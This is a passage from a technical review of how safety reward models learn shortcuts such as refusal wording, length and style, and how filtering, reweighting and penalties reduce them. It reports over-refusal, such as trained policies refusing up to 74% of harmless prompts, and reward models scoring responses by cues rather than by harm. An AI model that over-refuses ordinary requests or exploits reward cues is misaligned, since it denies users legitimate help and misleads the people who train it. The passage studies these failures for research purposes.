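Reversing the labels of about 500 pairs selected using the features, 0.5% of the total, lowered the safety score to 83.1%. The selected pairs therefore had a large and specific influence on safety rankings. If they contained the clearest refusals, reversing them would teach the new model to rank refusals below the other responses, and accuracy would fall whether the original model had learned to recognise harmfulness or refusal. Separate scores for the 490 refusal pairs and the 250 others would show whether the new model had switched to favouring compliance.

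Shi and colleagues also tried removing the pairs that the features supported least, at five different rates. Removing 4% of the data worked best, raising the safety scores to 94.2% and 96.5%. These gains are weak evidence of an improvement because they amount to about 14 and 12 of the 740 pairs and come from the best of the five rates.

### Searching for wrongly scored responses

A reward model can also help find its own errors. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) did this with a method they call REFORM. They trained Mistral 7B reward models on human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

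The search for good responses with low scores used a policy trained on the same preferences to write a response one token at a time. Each token was chosen from the policy's most probable next tokens, based on both its probability and how low a reward it gave the partial response. The search for bad responses with high scores used a second policy, trained on pairs with reversed labels, and chose tokens that raised the reward.

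In one example, a user asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Both original responses comply, and they scored 3.3 and 2.1. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and random capitals, which scored −1.2. The reward model may have penalised the refusal itself, which would be the opposite of a bias towards refusals, or it may have penalised the way the refusal was written. Scoring the same refusal with normal spelling would help show which. Poor spelling did not always lower the score, since a misspelled answer to a request for help with stealing personal data scored 6.0, well above both original responses.

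Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to have the most influence. They added the wrongly scored responses to the data with the correct labels and trained a new reward model from scratch.

They tested the old and new models by having Llama 3 70B edit chosen responses in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. They measured the result as

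percentage loss = 100 × (accuracy before the edit − accuracy after it) / accuracy before the edit.

A fall from 68.75% to 55%, for instance, would be a loss of 20%. The new models lost less on average, though capitalisation was a partial exception. Accuracy on unedited pairs changed little, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, the standard error of each figure is about two points. Retraining from scratch was important because updating the existing BeaverTails model on the new examples alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%.

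These results show that surface edits can disrupt a safety reward model and that examples of its errors can make it more robust. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because some edits changed more than the response's style. In the published padding example, Llama also rewrote the user's question and joined it to the answer in one run-on sentence. The original reward model's score fell from 4.6 to −15.4, which may be reasonable for such a text. A capitalisation example also changed the question, and comparing such a text with a rejected response to the original question would distort the measured loss. None of the four edits added or removed a refusal.

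### Which pairs a reward model memorises

A reward model can also rank a training pair correctly by memorising it, and the pairs it has to memorise reveal which rules it otherwise follows. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

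memorisation = P(correct ranking, pair in training) − P(correct ranking, pair held out),

averaging each probability over the relevant models. A pair with 0.9 in training and 0.3 when held out would have a value of 0.6. High values were rare, because the models gave most pairs a high probability of the correct ranking even when those pairs were held out.

Both datasets contain model-written responses ranked by the people chatting with the models. PRISM has 57,900 pairs, with responses from 21 models. Community has 137,000 pairs, and one model wrote all the responses to each message. The researchers measured features of the responses, such as length, politeness and compliance, and trained a small network to predict memorisation from them. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

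In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which models had written the two responses. The reward models favoured responses from certain models, roughly the ones people also liked best. When a less popular model had written the better response, the reward models tended to rank the pair wrongly unless they had trained on that pair. They had evidently learned to use a response's source as a cue and to memorise the exceptions.

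This result is the most direct evidence that reward models learn the source cue that generated pairs can contain. The reward models learned it even though people had labelled the pairs and 21 models had written the responses. When pairs are labelled by source alone, the cue has no exceptions, so a reward model can rely on it without increasing its training loss.

In PRISM, the reward models also easily ranked a compliant response above a refusal but had to memorise pairs in which people preferred the refusal. PRISM records general preferences, which usually favour compliance. In safety data, where refusals usually win, a reward model might learn the reverse rule and have to memorise the exceptions, in which the answer is harmless or the refusal is harmful. The study did not test this, but the same method could be used to do so.

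Third, the reward models gained most from training on pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, yet did hardly better on these pairs than on others when they were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because they think a reward model should use general rules for obvious cases and save memorisation for difficult ones. For PRISM, the researchers built the strength of each preference into the training objective, which probably explains part of the effect there, but the same pattern appears in Community, where they did not.

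The study measured associations and did not edit any responses, so it cannot prove that the source or a refusal caused a particular ranking. Each held-out estimate also comes from only five small models. A reduced rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### What the direct studies leave untested

Language models wrote nearly all the responses in these studies, so almost all of the pairs count as generated. The studies differ more in their labels:

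| Study | Training pairs | Source of the labels | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* | Chat and mathematics | GPT-4's ratings for chat; correctness for mathematics | New wording and new subjects |
| Shi and colleagues | Safety | Preference labels and labels on single responses | Reversing or removing selected pairs |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Safety | People | Four surface edits |
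| Verhoeven and colleagues | General preferences | People | Training with and without each pair |

None of these studies added a fluent refusal phrase to a harmful response and measured how much the score rose, although that simple test exposed the problem in guard models. None trained two safety reward models on sets of pairs that differed only in how often refusal and harmlessness coincide. They also did not test the effect of replacing human labels with a model's labels for the same responses. Verhoeven and colleagues list reward models trained on AI feedback as a subject for future work.

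### Effects on the policy

If a reward model overvalues refusals, a policy trained on its scores should start refusing harmless requests. Policies often do so after safety training, but this alone does not show that the reward model learned a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues, in *DeShortcut-Align*, trained three reasoning models with GRPO. GPT-4o supplied the reward as a model judge, using different instructions for harmful and harmless prompts, and a response that was badly formatted or incoherent got zero. The researchers then measured how often the policies refused harmless prompts and how often they withstood harmful ones:

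| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | DeShortcut-Align with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Harmless prompts refused | 1.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| | Harmful prompts withstood | 46.4% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | Harmless prompts refused | 3.0% | 42.3% | 20.3% |
| | Harmful prompts withstood | 60.9% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Harmless prompts refused | 12.3% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
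| | Harmful prompts withstood | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

The method had two parts. The first masked each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much this changed the probability that the model would refuse. GPT-4o then used up to 15 of the most influential words to write a harmless prompt, such as a question about defending against an attack, which was added to the training data. The second part trained the policy to respond the same way whether or not it could attend to the formatting template around the prompt.

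The harmless prompts accounted for nearly all of the reduction in refusals. For the 7B model, the refusal rate was 70.0% with only the template part and 28.7% with only the harmless prompts. Without those prompts, the safety data consisted of harmful requests, so the policy could learn to refuse too much even from a perfect judge, which would give full marks for refusing every request. A developer would have to show that a reward model scores refusals of harmless prompts too highly before blaming it for excessive refusal.

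In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) observed a safety reward that stopped being informative early in training. They wanted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful readings of a request in its reasoning but still give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for moderately harmful reasoning and for a safe final answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scored both. On harmless prompts, a reward model and a model judge scored helpfulness.

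When the two safety rewards were added together, the safety of the answers soon levelled off near its maximum, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. Applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer solved the problem.

The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of withstanding attacks and answering harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on answer safety alone. The measure is a quadratic mean, which is an odd way to summarise a trade-off because it slightly favours unbalanced results. Scores of 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.906, while two scores of 0.9 give 0.900.

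Neither of these safety rewards came from a model trained on pairs, which matters once the policy has become safe. If a judge gives every sampled response full marks, all the GRPO advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has no maximum score. Its scores still differ between equally harmless responses, and GRPO enlarges those differences even if they reflect only tone. A policy trained with such a reward model could keep drifting towards a favoured style long after its answers had stopped getting safer.

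Pathmanathan and Huang compared their original and retrained BeaverTails safety reward models, both learned from pairs, by using each to pick the best of 16 responses, to train a policy with PPO, and to label pairs for DPO. Gemini's harmfulness scores were slightly lower with the retrained model in all three cases. But the scale ran from 1 for a complete refusal to 5 for fulfilling a harmful request, so a policy that had only learned to refuse more often would also have looked safer.

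## Adversarial filtering: removing pairs that a weak model can already sort

Developers can reduce shortcut learning by removing training pairs that a model can rank by style alone. In adversarial filtering, a developer trains a weak model on part of a dataset, finds the remaining examples that the model labels correctly, and removes or replaces them. The method comes from research on common-sense reasoning, and its use there shows how it can fail.

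### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers et al., 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a multiple-choice test about everyday events. Each question gives a video caption, the start of the next caption and four possible endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote most of the others. A classifier could therefore find the answer by recognising which ending a person had written.

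To prevent this, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and filtered them in repeated rounds. In each round, they split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to pick the real ending, and ran it on the other 20%. When the classifier scored the real ending above a wrong one, they replaced the wrong one with a candidate that it scored higher. The classifier combined four small models limited to simple features, such as length or the 100 most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

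BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, where guessing would give 25%, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. The four small models used for filtering had missed cues that a stronger model could use.

HellaSwag then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the generator's writing differed too much from people's. On endings from GPT, a better generator, it fell below 30%. The resulting dataset, also called HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions. People answered 95.6% of them correctly and BERT 47.3%.

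Newer models can exploit HellaSwag too. When Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues removed the context from its questions (*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, 2025), two 32-billion-parameter models still chose the right ending 62% and 65% of the time. A model annotator found utterly implausible wording among the wrong endings of 85% of the questions.

Successful filtering shows only that one classifier can no longer sort the data. Filtering also can't remove a difference that all the candidates share. If every rejected response comes from the same unsafe model, choosing among its responses may leave a floor on the classifier's accuracy, like SWAG's 75%.

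### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes examples instead of replacing them. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. On SNLI, it worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the examples and set those examples aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
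2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on 50,000 of them, and use it to label the rest. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75 or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

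The repetition matters. When the researchers used one classifier and removed the same number of examples in a single pass, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on what was left, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure. The strictest filter kept 92,000 of 550,000 training examples:

| | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 training examples | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
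| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

A low score on filtered data does not show that filtering improves a model, so the researchers also trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 examples and tested it on other datasets. One was HANS, whose sentence pairs share many words although one sentence does not follow from the other. Training on the filtered set instead of the full dataset raised accuracy on the three types of HANS example from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered accuracy on all three. But "does not follow" was the correct answer for all of these examples, so a model that merely predicted entailment less often would also have improved.

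On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool models, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 6.6 points after further training on its own examples. On seven other groups of test examples, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.1. Filtering helped most on test examples that contradicted a known shortcut.

### Adapting the filter to response pairs

AFLite labels single examples, but a response pair needs a ranking. Let φ(y) be the list of features of a response. The filter can then use the difference between the two responses,

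d = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻),

and a classifier with weights w ranks the pair correctly if w · d > 0. Minimising −log σ(w · d) is the same as training a reward model with the score w · φ(y), so the filter is a very small reward model. It must have no constant term. The difference always runs from chosen to rejected, so a constant could rank every pair correctly without using any feature.

The filter should keep or drop whole pairs. WinoGrande's questions came in twins, nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, so most words appeared equally often with either answer. AFLite scored each sentence separately, and about a third of the questions it kept had lost their twin. Groups of edited responses, such as the four that cover every combination of harm and manner, should also be kept or dropped together.

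The most important choice is which features the filter uses. RoBERTa's features represent meaning as well as style, so a filter that used them on safety pairs would also remove pairs in which the harm is easy to recognise. A safer filter uses only features that carry little information about content, such as length, punctuation, layout, function words and refusal cues. Counting these separately for each type of prompt would also catch a cue that predicts the preferred response for some topics and the rejected response for others.

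In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) applied this filtering outside safety, to TruthfulQA, which pairs a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. A classifier using six features, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary, identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions.

The method repeatedly removes the pair that most strongly follows the dataset's overall trends in these six features, then refits the classifier. Once the classifier's AUROC is low enough, the method restores any pair that does not raise the AUROC above the limit. This left 476 pairs and lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528, close to chance. AFLite left an AUROC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs, but this measure favours the other method, which was designed around the six features.

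Even these features carry some content. Negation was the most informative feature. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny one. Refusal cues raise the same problem in safety pairs.

### An example with six pairs

Each of the six invented pairs below has two features. The refusal feature is +1 if only the chosen response has a refusal cue, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. The length feature is +1 if the chosen response is shorter and −1 if it is longer.

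| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Refusal | Length | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief refusal to insult a colleague | Several insults | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Brief refusal to spread a rumour | A detailed rumour | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Long, reasoned refusal to forge a sick note | A short forged note | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Brief refusal to write a threat | A long threat | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
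| 5 | Long, polite complaint to a neighbour | A short, abusive complaint | 0 | −1 | 0.0 |
| 6 | Brief, polite criticism of a report | An apology, then a long insult | −1 | +1 | 0.0 |

For simplicity, each weight is the sum of its feature over the training pairs. Suppose the filter holds out pairs 3 and 6 and trains the classifier on the other four. The refusal weight is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, and the length weight is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Pair 3 scores 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so the classifier ranks it correctly. Pair 6 scores 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1, so the classifier ranks it wrongly.

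There are 15 ways to hold out two of the six pairs, and each pair is held out in five of them. The classifier sorts pairs 1, 2 and 4 correctly all five times, pair 3 only in the split above, and pairs 5 and 6 never. With a cutoff of 0.75, the filter removes pairs 1, 2 and 4. If the filter then trains the classifier on two of the three remaining pairs at a time, no pair reaches the cutoff and the filter stops.

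Before filtering, picking the response with the refusal cue and guessing on ties would rank 75% of the pairs correctly. After filtering, it ranks 50% correctly. However, the chosen response was shorter in four of the six original pairs and is longer in two of the three that remain. Removing too many pairs at once can reverse an artifact, so a developer should remove pairs in small batches and check every feature after each batch.

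### Losing the plain cases

In the example, the filter removed three plain refusals of harmful requests, which a reward model must still rank correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering can remove whole skills from a benchmark because the filtering model already has them. The objection is at least as serious for training data, since a reward model may not learn a skill if the filter has removed the examples of it.

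Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured this cost. They looked for short phrases in SNLI's hypotheses that predicted a label, such as "video games", which indicated a contradiction 85% of the time. They removed every training example that contained such a phrase and retrained InferSent, an older model. In the "easy" test examples, all such phrases point to the correct label, and in the "hard" ones they all point to a wrong label:

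| Training data kept | All test examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| 67.4% | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| 43.8% | 80.9% | 86.4% | 61.5% |
| 19.8% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 58.0% |
| 4.0% | 66.9% | 64.6% | 56.0% |

At best, filtering raised accuracy on hard examples by 2.6 points but lowered it on easy ones by 10.8 points. The gain is uncertain because there were only 327 hard examples. The strictest filter lowered accuracy on both groups.

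A developer can limit the loss by keeping some of the easy pairs. If a refusal cue is right in 950 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 50, keeping the 50 exceptions and only 50 of the 950 others makes the cue uninformative. Removing all 950 would teach the reward model the opposite rule.

A cue that is usually right in one harm category and usually wrong in another can look balanced across the whole dataset. Balancing each category separately prevents this, but it shrinks the categories by different amounts. Suppose the figures above are for pairs about weapons, and the cue is right in 700 of 1,000 pairs about harassment. Balancing leaves 100 pairs about weapons and 600 about harassment, so weapons fall from half of the data to a seventh. To restore that share, the developer would need to write more weapons pairs in which the cue is wrong.

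Weighting the pairs avoids discarding any. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) weights each example by 1/P, where P is the probability that a hypothesis-only model gives the correct label. In the weapons data, each of the 950 pairs would get a weight of 1/0.95 and each of the 50 exceptions a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. Both groups would then have a total weight of 1,000, so the cue would be uninformative. The drawback is that 50 pairs would have as much influence as the other 950.

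With a milder version of these weights, the accuracy of a model trained on MultiNLI rose from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, a dataset in which MultiNLI's artifacts are misleading. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from about 76% to 72%.

Rewriting keeps the plain cases and gives them equal weight. In the six-pair example, the developer could add an apology to the rumour in pair 2, which changes its refusal feature from +1 to 0. In pair 4, they could add an apology to the threat and replace the refusal with a firm but civil letter, which changes the feature from +1 to −1. The refusal features then add up to zero, and all six pairs remain. The developer should rewrite both responses in a pair so that traces of editing don't appear on only one side. They should also rerun the filter, because the edits change the lengths of the responses.

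Some developers could choose better pairs without generating new responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes generating several candidate responses per prompt and randomly selecting one chosen and one rejected response. Nvidia could instead select the pair that a style-only classifier is least able to rank, as in SWAG.

### Wrong and disputed labels

A filter that removes predictable examples tends to keep mislabelled ones. If annotators accidentally mark a refusal as worse than a harmful answer, the pair contradicts the refusal cue, so the filter treats it as a valuable exception. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and the filter keeps 200 pairs, including all 20. The error rate rises from 2% to 10%. Weighting by 1/P has the same effect.

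Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used AFLite to filter test sets. Five people had labelled each test example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filtering model, the less they had agreed on the examples that remained. The researchers could not tell whether these examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or simply difficult.

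In a test with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues found that AFLite removed most of the examples whose labels they had deliberately reversed. This seems to contradict the objection that filtering keeps mislabeled pairs. But a filter removes mislabeled pairs only when the artifact predicts the wrong label. When a refusal is mistakenly marked as rejected, the artifact predicts the correct label, so the filter tends to keep the pair. The best way to address the objection is to have people check the labels of the pairs that remain, which takes less work than checking the whole dataset.

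### Filtering against one model

Phang and colleagues compared 18 models, using each as the filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended on the filter, and nearly every model dropped several places when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. Bowman and Dahl add that a model can score better on such a test by making different errors from the filter's, even if it doesn't make fewer.

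This is a strong objection to filtering a reward model's test set, particularly with a model from the same family. It matters less for training data, where the aim is not a fair comparison. A filter that uses a short list of style features also avoids favouring any pretrained model, but it misses any cue not on the list. A developer can look for missed cues by training a different kind of model on masked responses from the filtered pairs.

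### Use on safety data

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applied adversarial filtering to safety preference pairs. The closest work filters for other purposes. *SAFER*, for example, removed the pairs that its safety features supported least, which is nearly the reverse of removing the easiest pairs.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) filtered for correct labels, using GPT-4o mini to check 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. It kept only the 10,931 pairs (12%) with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. One of its examples of a labelling failure is a pair with a refusal marked as the worse response, which is the kind of error that an adversarial filter would keep.

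But their filter also removes every comparison between two safe responses, including those between a good refusal and a bad one. The remaining pairs probably link refusal and harmlessness more closely than the original data did. A developer who wants both correct labels and balanced style would have to check the labels first and then measure the style cues again.

Nobody appears to know how far such balancing should go for safety pairs. *More is Less* suggested that moderately separable pairs produce the safest policies, which would be a reason to stop filtering before a weak model's accuracy falls to chance. Filtering also cannot supply examples missing from the dataset, whereas REFORM and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), among others, add new responses that a reward model has scored wrongly.

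## Training a reward model to rely less on style

A developer can also keep the existing pairs and change what the reward model learns from them, rather than discarding pairs or adding newly written responses, as REFORM and retraining on counterfactual pairs do. Such methods reuse the existing responses in new combinations, penalise or down-weight reliance on style during training, or correct the model afterwards. Only some require the developer to name the cue in advance, and most of their tests concern general helpfulness.

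### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", starts from a causal model of preference labels. The contextual signal S depends on the prompt and both responses, and measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The artifact A depends only on the responses, and covers features such as length, bold text or a stock phrase. The goal is a reward model whose ranking depends on S but not on A.

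Suppose the probability that the first response wins is σ(β_s S + β_a A). Ordinary pairs cannot separate S and A when they are perfectly correlated, because training can move weight from S to A without changing any prediction. Both responses in an ordinary pair also answer the prompt, so a model can often rank them without using the prompt.

Liu and colleagues therefore borrow responses from elsewhere in the dataset. They match each prompt with two others at random, which gives six responses and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, and fixed rules label the other 14:

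- Eight pairs combine a response written for the prompt with a borrowed one. The prompt's own response wins, even if it was the rejected response in the original pair.
- Six pairs combine two borrowed responses. They count as ties, with a target probability of 0.5.

For example, suppose bold text is an artifact that appears in 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones. Ranking by bold text alone gets 90% of the original pairs right. In the eight new pairs with a winner, originally chosen and originally rejected responses win equally often, so bold text is right only half the time. Across all nine pairs with a winner, its accuracy falls to 54%.

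To filter the new pairs, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on about 700,000 pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which resembles adversarial filtering. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

Their reward models read both responses together and output the probability that one is better, instead of scoring each response separately. On RewardBench, pairwise accuracy was:

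| Base model | Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 96.5% | 42.5% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RRM | 97.2% | 49.0% | 72.7% | 70.1% |

RRM also produced better policies. For policies trained with DPO on pairs labelled by a 9B reward model, using RRM instead of the ordinary reward model raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. It also shortened the average response from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

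The researchers also ran a more direct test by planting an artifact in the training data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. They then used each model to pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which began with the phrase. The ordinary model picked those responses more often than RRM did.

The paper also offers a proof that training on the enlarged data removes the causal link between artifact and label, but this claims too much. The proof relies on the fact that the labels of the new pairs do not depend on the artifact. A model could learn to prefer the relevant response in those pairs and still use the artifact when both responses are relevant, which is the comparison a reward model mostly makes in practice. The ties should discourage the model from using artifacts to choose between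 equally irrelevant responses, but leaving them out hardly changed the trained policy, whose adjusted win rate was 51.7%.

### Why borrowed responses suit safety poorly

RRM treats everything in a response that does not depend on the prompt as an artifact, but some harm does not depend on the prompt. Working instructions for a weapon, for example, are harmful after any question.

Suppose all three prompts are harmful requests, each with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. RRM's rules then label the 14 new pairs as follows:

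| New pair | Number | RRM's label | Does it agree with harmfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own refusal, borrowed refusal | 2 | Own refusal wins | Both are harmless |
| Own refusal, borrowed harmful answer | 2 | Own refusal wins | Yes |
| Own harmful answer, borrowed refusal | 2 | Harmful answer wins | No |
| Own harmful answer, borrowed harmful answer | 2 | Own answer wins | Depends on which is worse |
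| Two borrowed refusals | 1 | Tie | Yes |
| Two borrowed harmful answers | 1 | Tie | Depends on which is worse |
| Borrowed refusal, borrowed harmful answer | 4 | Tie | No, if the answer is harmful after any prompt |

Up to six of the 14 labels are therefore wrong for a safety reward model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix and suggest using a separate safety model to remove pairs with an unsafe winner, or having a model check the labels against written rules, but they tested neither. The damage might not show up in their experiment, because fewer than 27,000 of the training pairs came from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

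Removing the wrongly labeled pairs also removes much of the benefit. Suppose 90% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones contain a refusal cue. If the developer drops the four pairs in which the prompt's own harmful answer wins, the cue correctly ranks 74% of the remaining pairs that have a winner, compared with 54% if the developer keeps all the pairs. The dropped pairs weaken the cue because they include the ones in which a refusal loses.

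Borrowing responses from other prompts works better when the prompt is harmless. If the prompt is about bread, for example, a refusal borrowed from a harmful request is ranked below an ordinary answer, which teaches the model not to favour refusals everywhere. This may explain some of the 9B model's gain on RewardBench's safety section, although this can't be confirmed from the combined score. The researchers attribute the smaller model's weaker safety and reasoning results to safety and reasoning being partly independent of the prompt.

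In April 2026, Chu and colleagues proposed a decoder that also ties the reward to the prompt, by favouring responses from which the prompt's intent can be recovered. This signal has a similar gap for safety, because an insult about a colleague's report reveals the request about as well as a refusal that names it, while "I can't help with that" reveals almost nothing. Recoverability measures whether a response fits its prompt, so harmfulness would still need a separate signal.

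### PRISM: penalties on named features

PRISM (unrelated to the dataset of the same name), a method from Ye and colleagues, assumes that changing a response's style, for example by making it longer or more formal, should not change its reward. Making the reward exactly unaffected by every possible change of style is impractical to compute, so PRISM measures a few features and penalises the reward model for relying on them.

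Simple rules measure length and lexical diversity, which is the share of distinct words in a response. GPT-4o rates other features, such as sycophancy and tone, from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K trains the model to produce a wider reward gap when the features are similar, because style cannot explain the label in those pairs. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch of responses.

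The first penalty is probably weak. The researchers never set λ₁ above 0.1, so the penalty changes the difference between the scores by at most 0.1. At a difference of 2, this increases the gradient for a pair by only about 9%. Most of the effect may come from R, but confirming this would require testing each penalty alone.

PRISM used the same mixture of datasets as RRM, including the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. With Llama 3 8B, it was 91.1% accurate on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training. On RM-Bench, the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero, but accuracy on hard comparisons was only 46.9%, about the same as Skywork's. Evidently, removing a correlation across a whole benchmark does not guarantee correct rankings when style and quality conflict.

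The developer has to name the features in advance, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Their list does not include refusal wording, and adding it would penalise correct scores that correlate with that wording. Suppose half of the responses are harmless, and refusal cues appear in 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the harmful ones. If a reward model correctly gave 1 to every harmless response and 0 to every harmful one, its scores would have a correlation of 0.8 with the cue, and R would penalise them. The same concern applies outside safety, because the researchers' implementation includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness among the features it penalises.

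### DynaCF: giving less weight to sensitive pairs

A correlation penalty applies to a whole batch, but a reward model may rely on style for some pairs and not others. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures this reliance for each pair during training. Before training, fixed rules produce edited versions of the chosen response by removing formatting, repetition, excess length or overconfident wording. The rejected response stays the same.

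Let m be the current difference between the two scores, and m_k the difference after edit k. The sensitivity s and the pair's weight w are

s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the ranking)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose m is 2.0 and two edits reduce it to 1.8 and 1.6. The average change is 0.3 and neither edit reverses the ranking, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7 in the Bradley–Terry loss. An average change of 0.9 or more would give it the minimum weight. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a change of 0.9 matters much less for a model whose scores typically differ by 10 than for one whose scores differ by 1.

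Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a general dataset of human preferences, and tested them on three benchmarks with safety sections. Safety scores rose on all three:

| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, safety | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

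Updating the weights regularly during training raised the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score to 73.1, from 69.0 with ordinary training. Calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will later cause it to learn them. Adding a loss on the edited pairs also lowered the scores, perhaps because some edits removed useful content.

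The developer must name DynaCF's kinds of edits in advance, and these did not include removing a refusal. Adding that edit would not be enough for safety data, because DynaCF discards an edit if too few of the original words remain, and a pair with no valid edits keeps its full weight. Deleting the refusal from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" leaves nothing, so pairs that favor the plainest refusals would keep their full weight. DynaCF also never edits the rejected response, so it would not detect a reward model that scores an insult higher when it includes an apology.

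### Correcting a finished reward model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) introduces mechanistic reward shaping, which requires no retraining. The method finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that corresponds to a bias and removes that direction before the final layer calculates the score.

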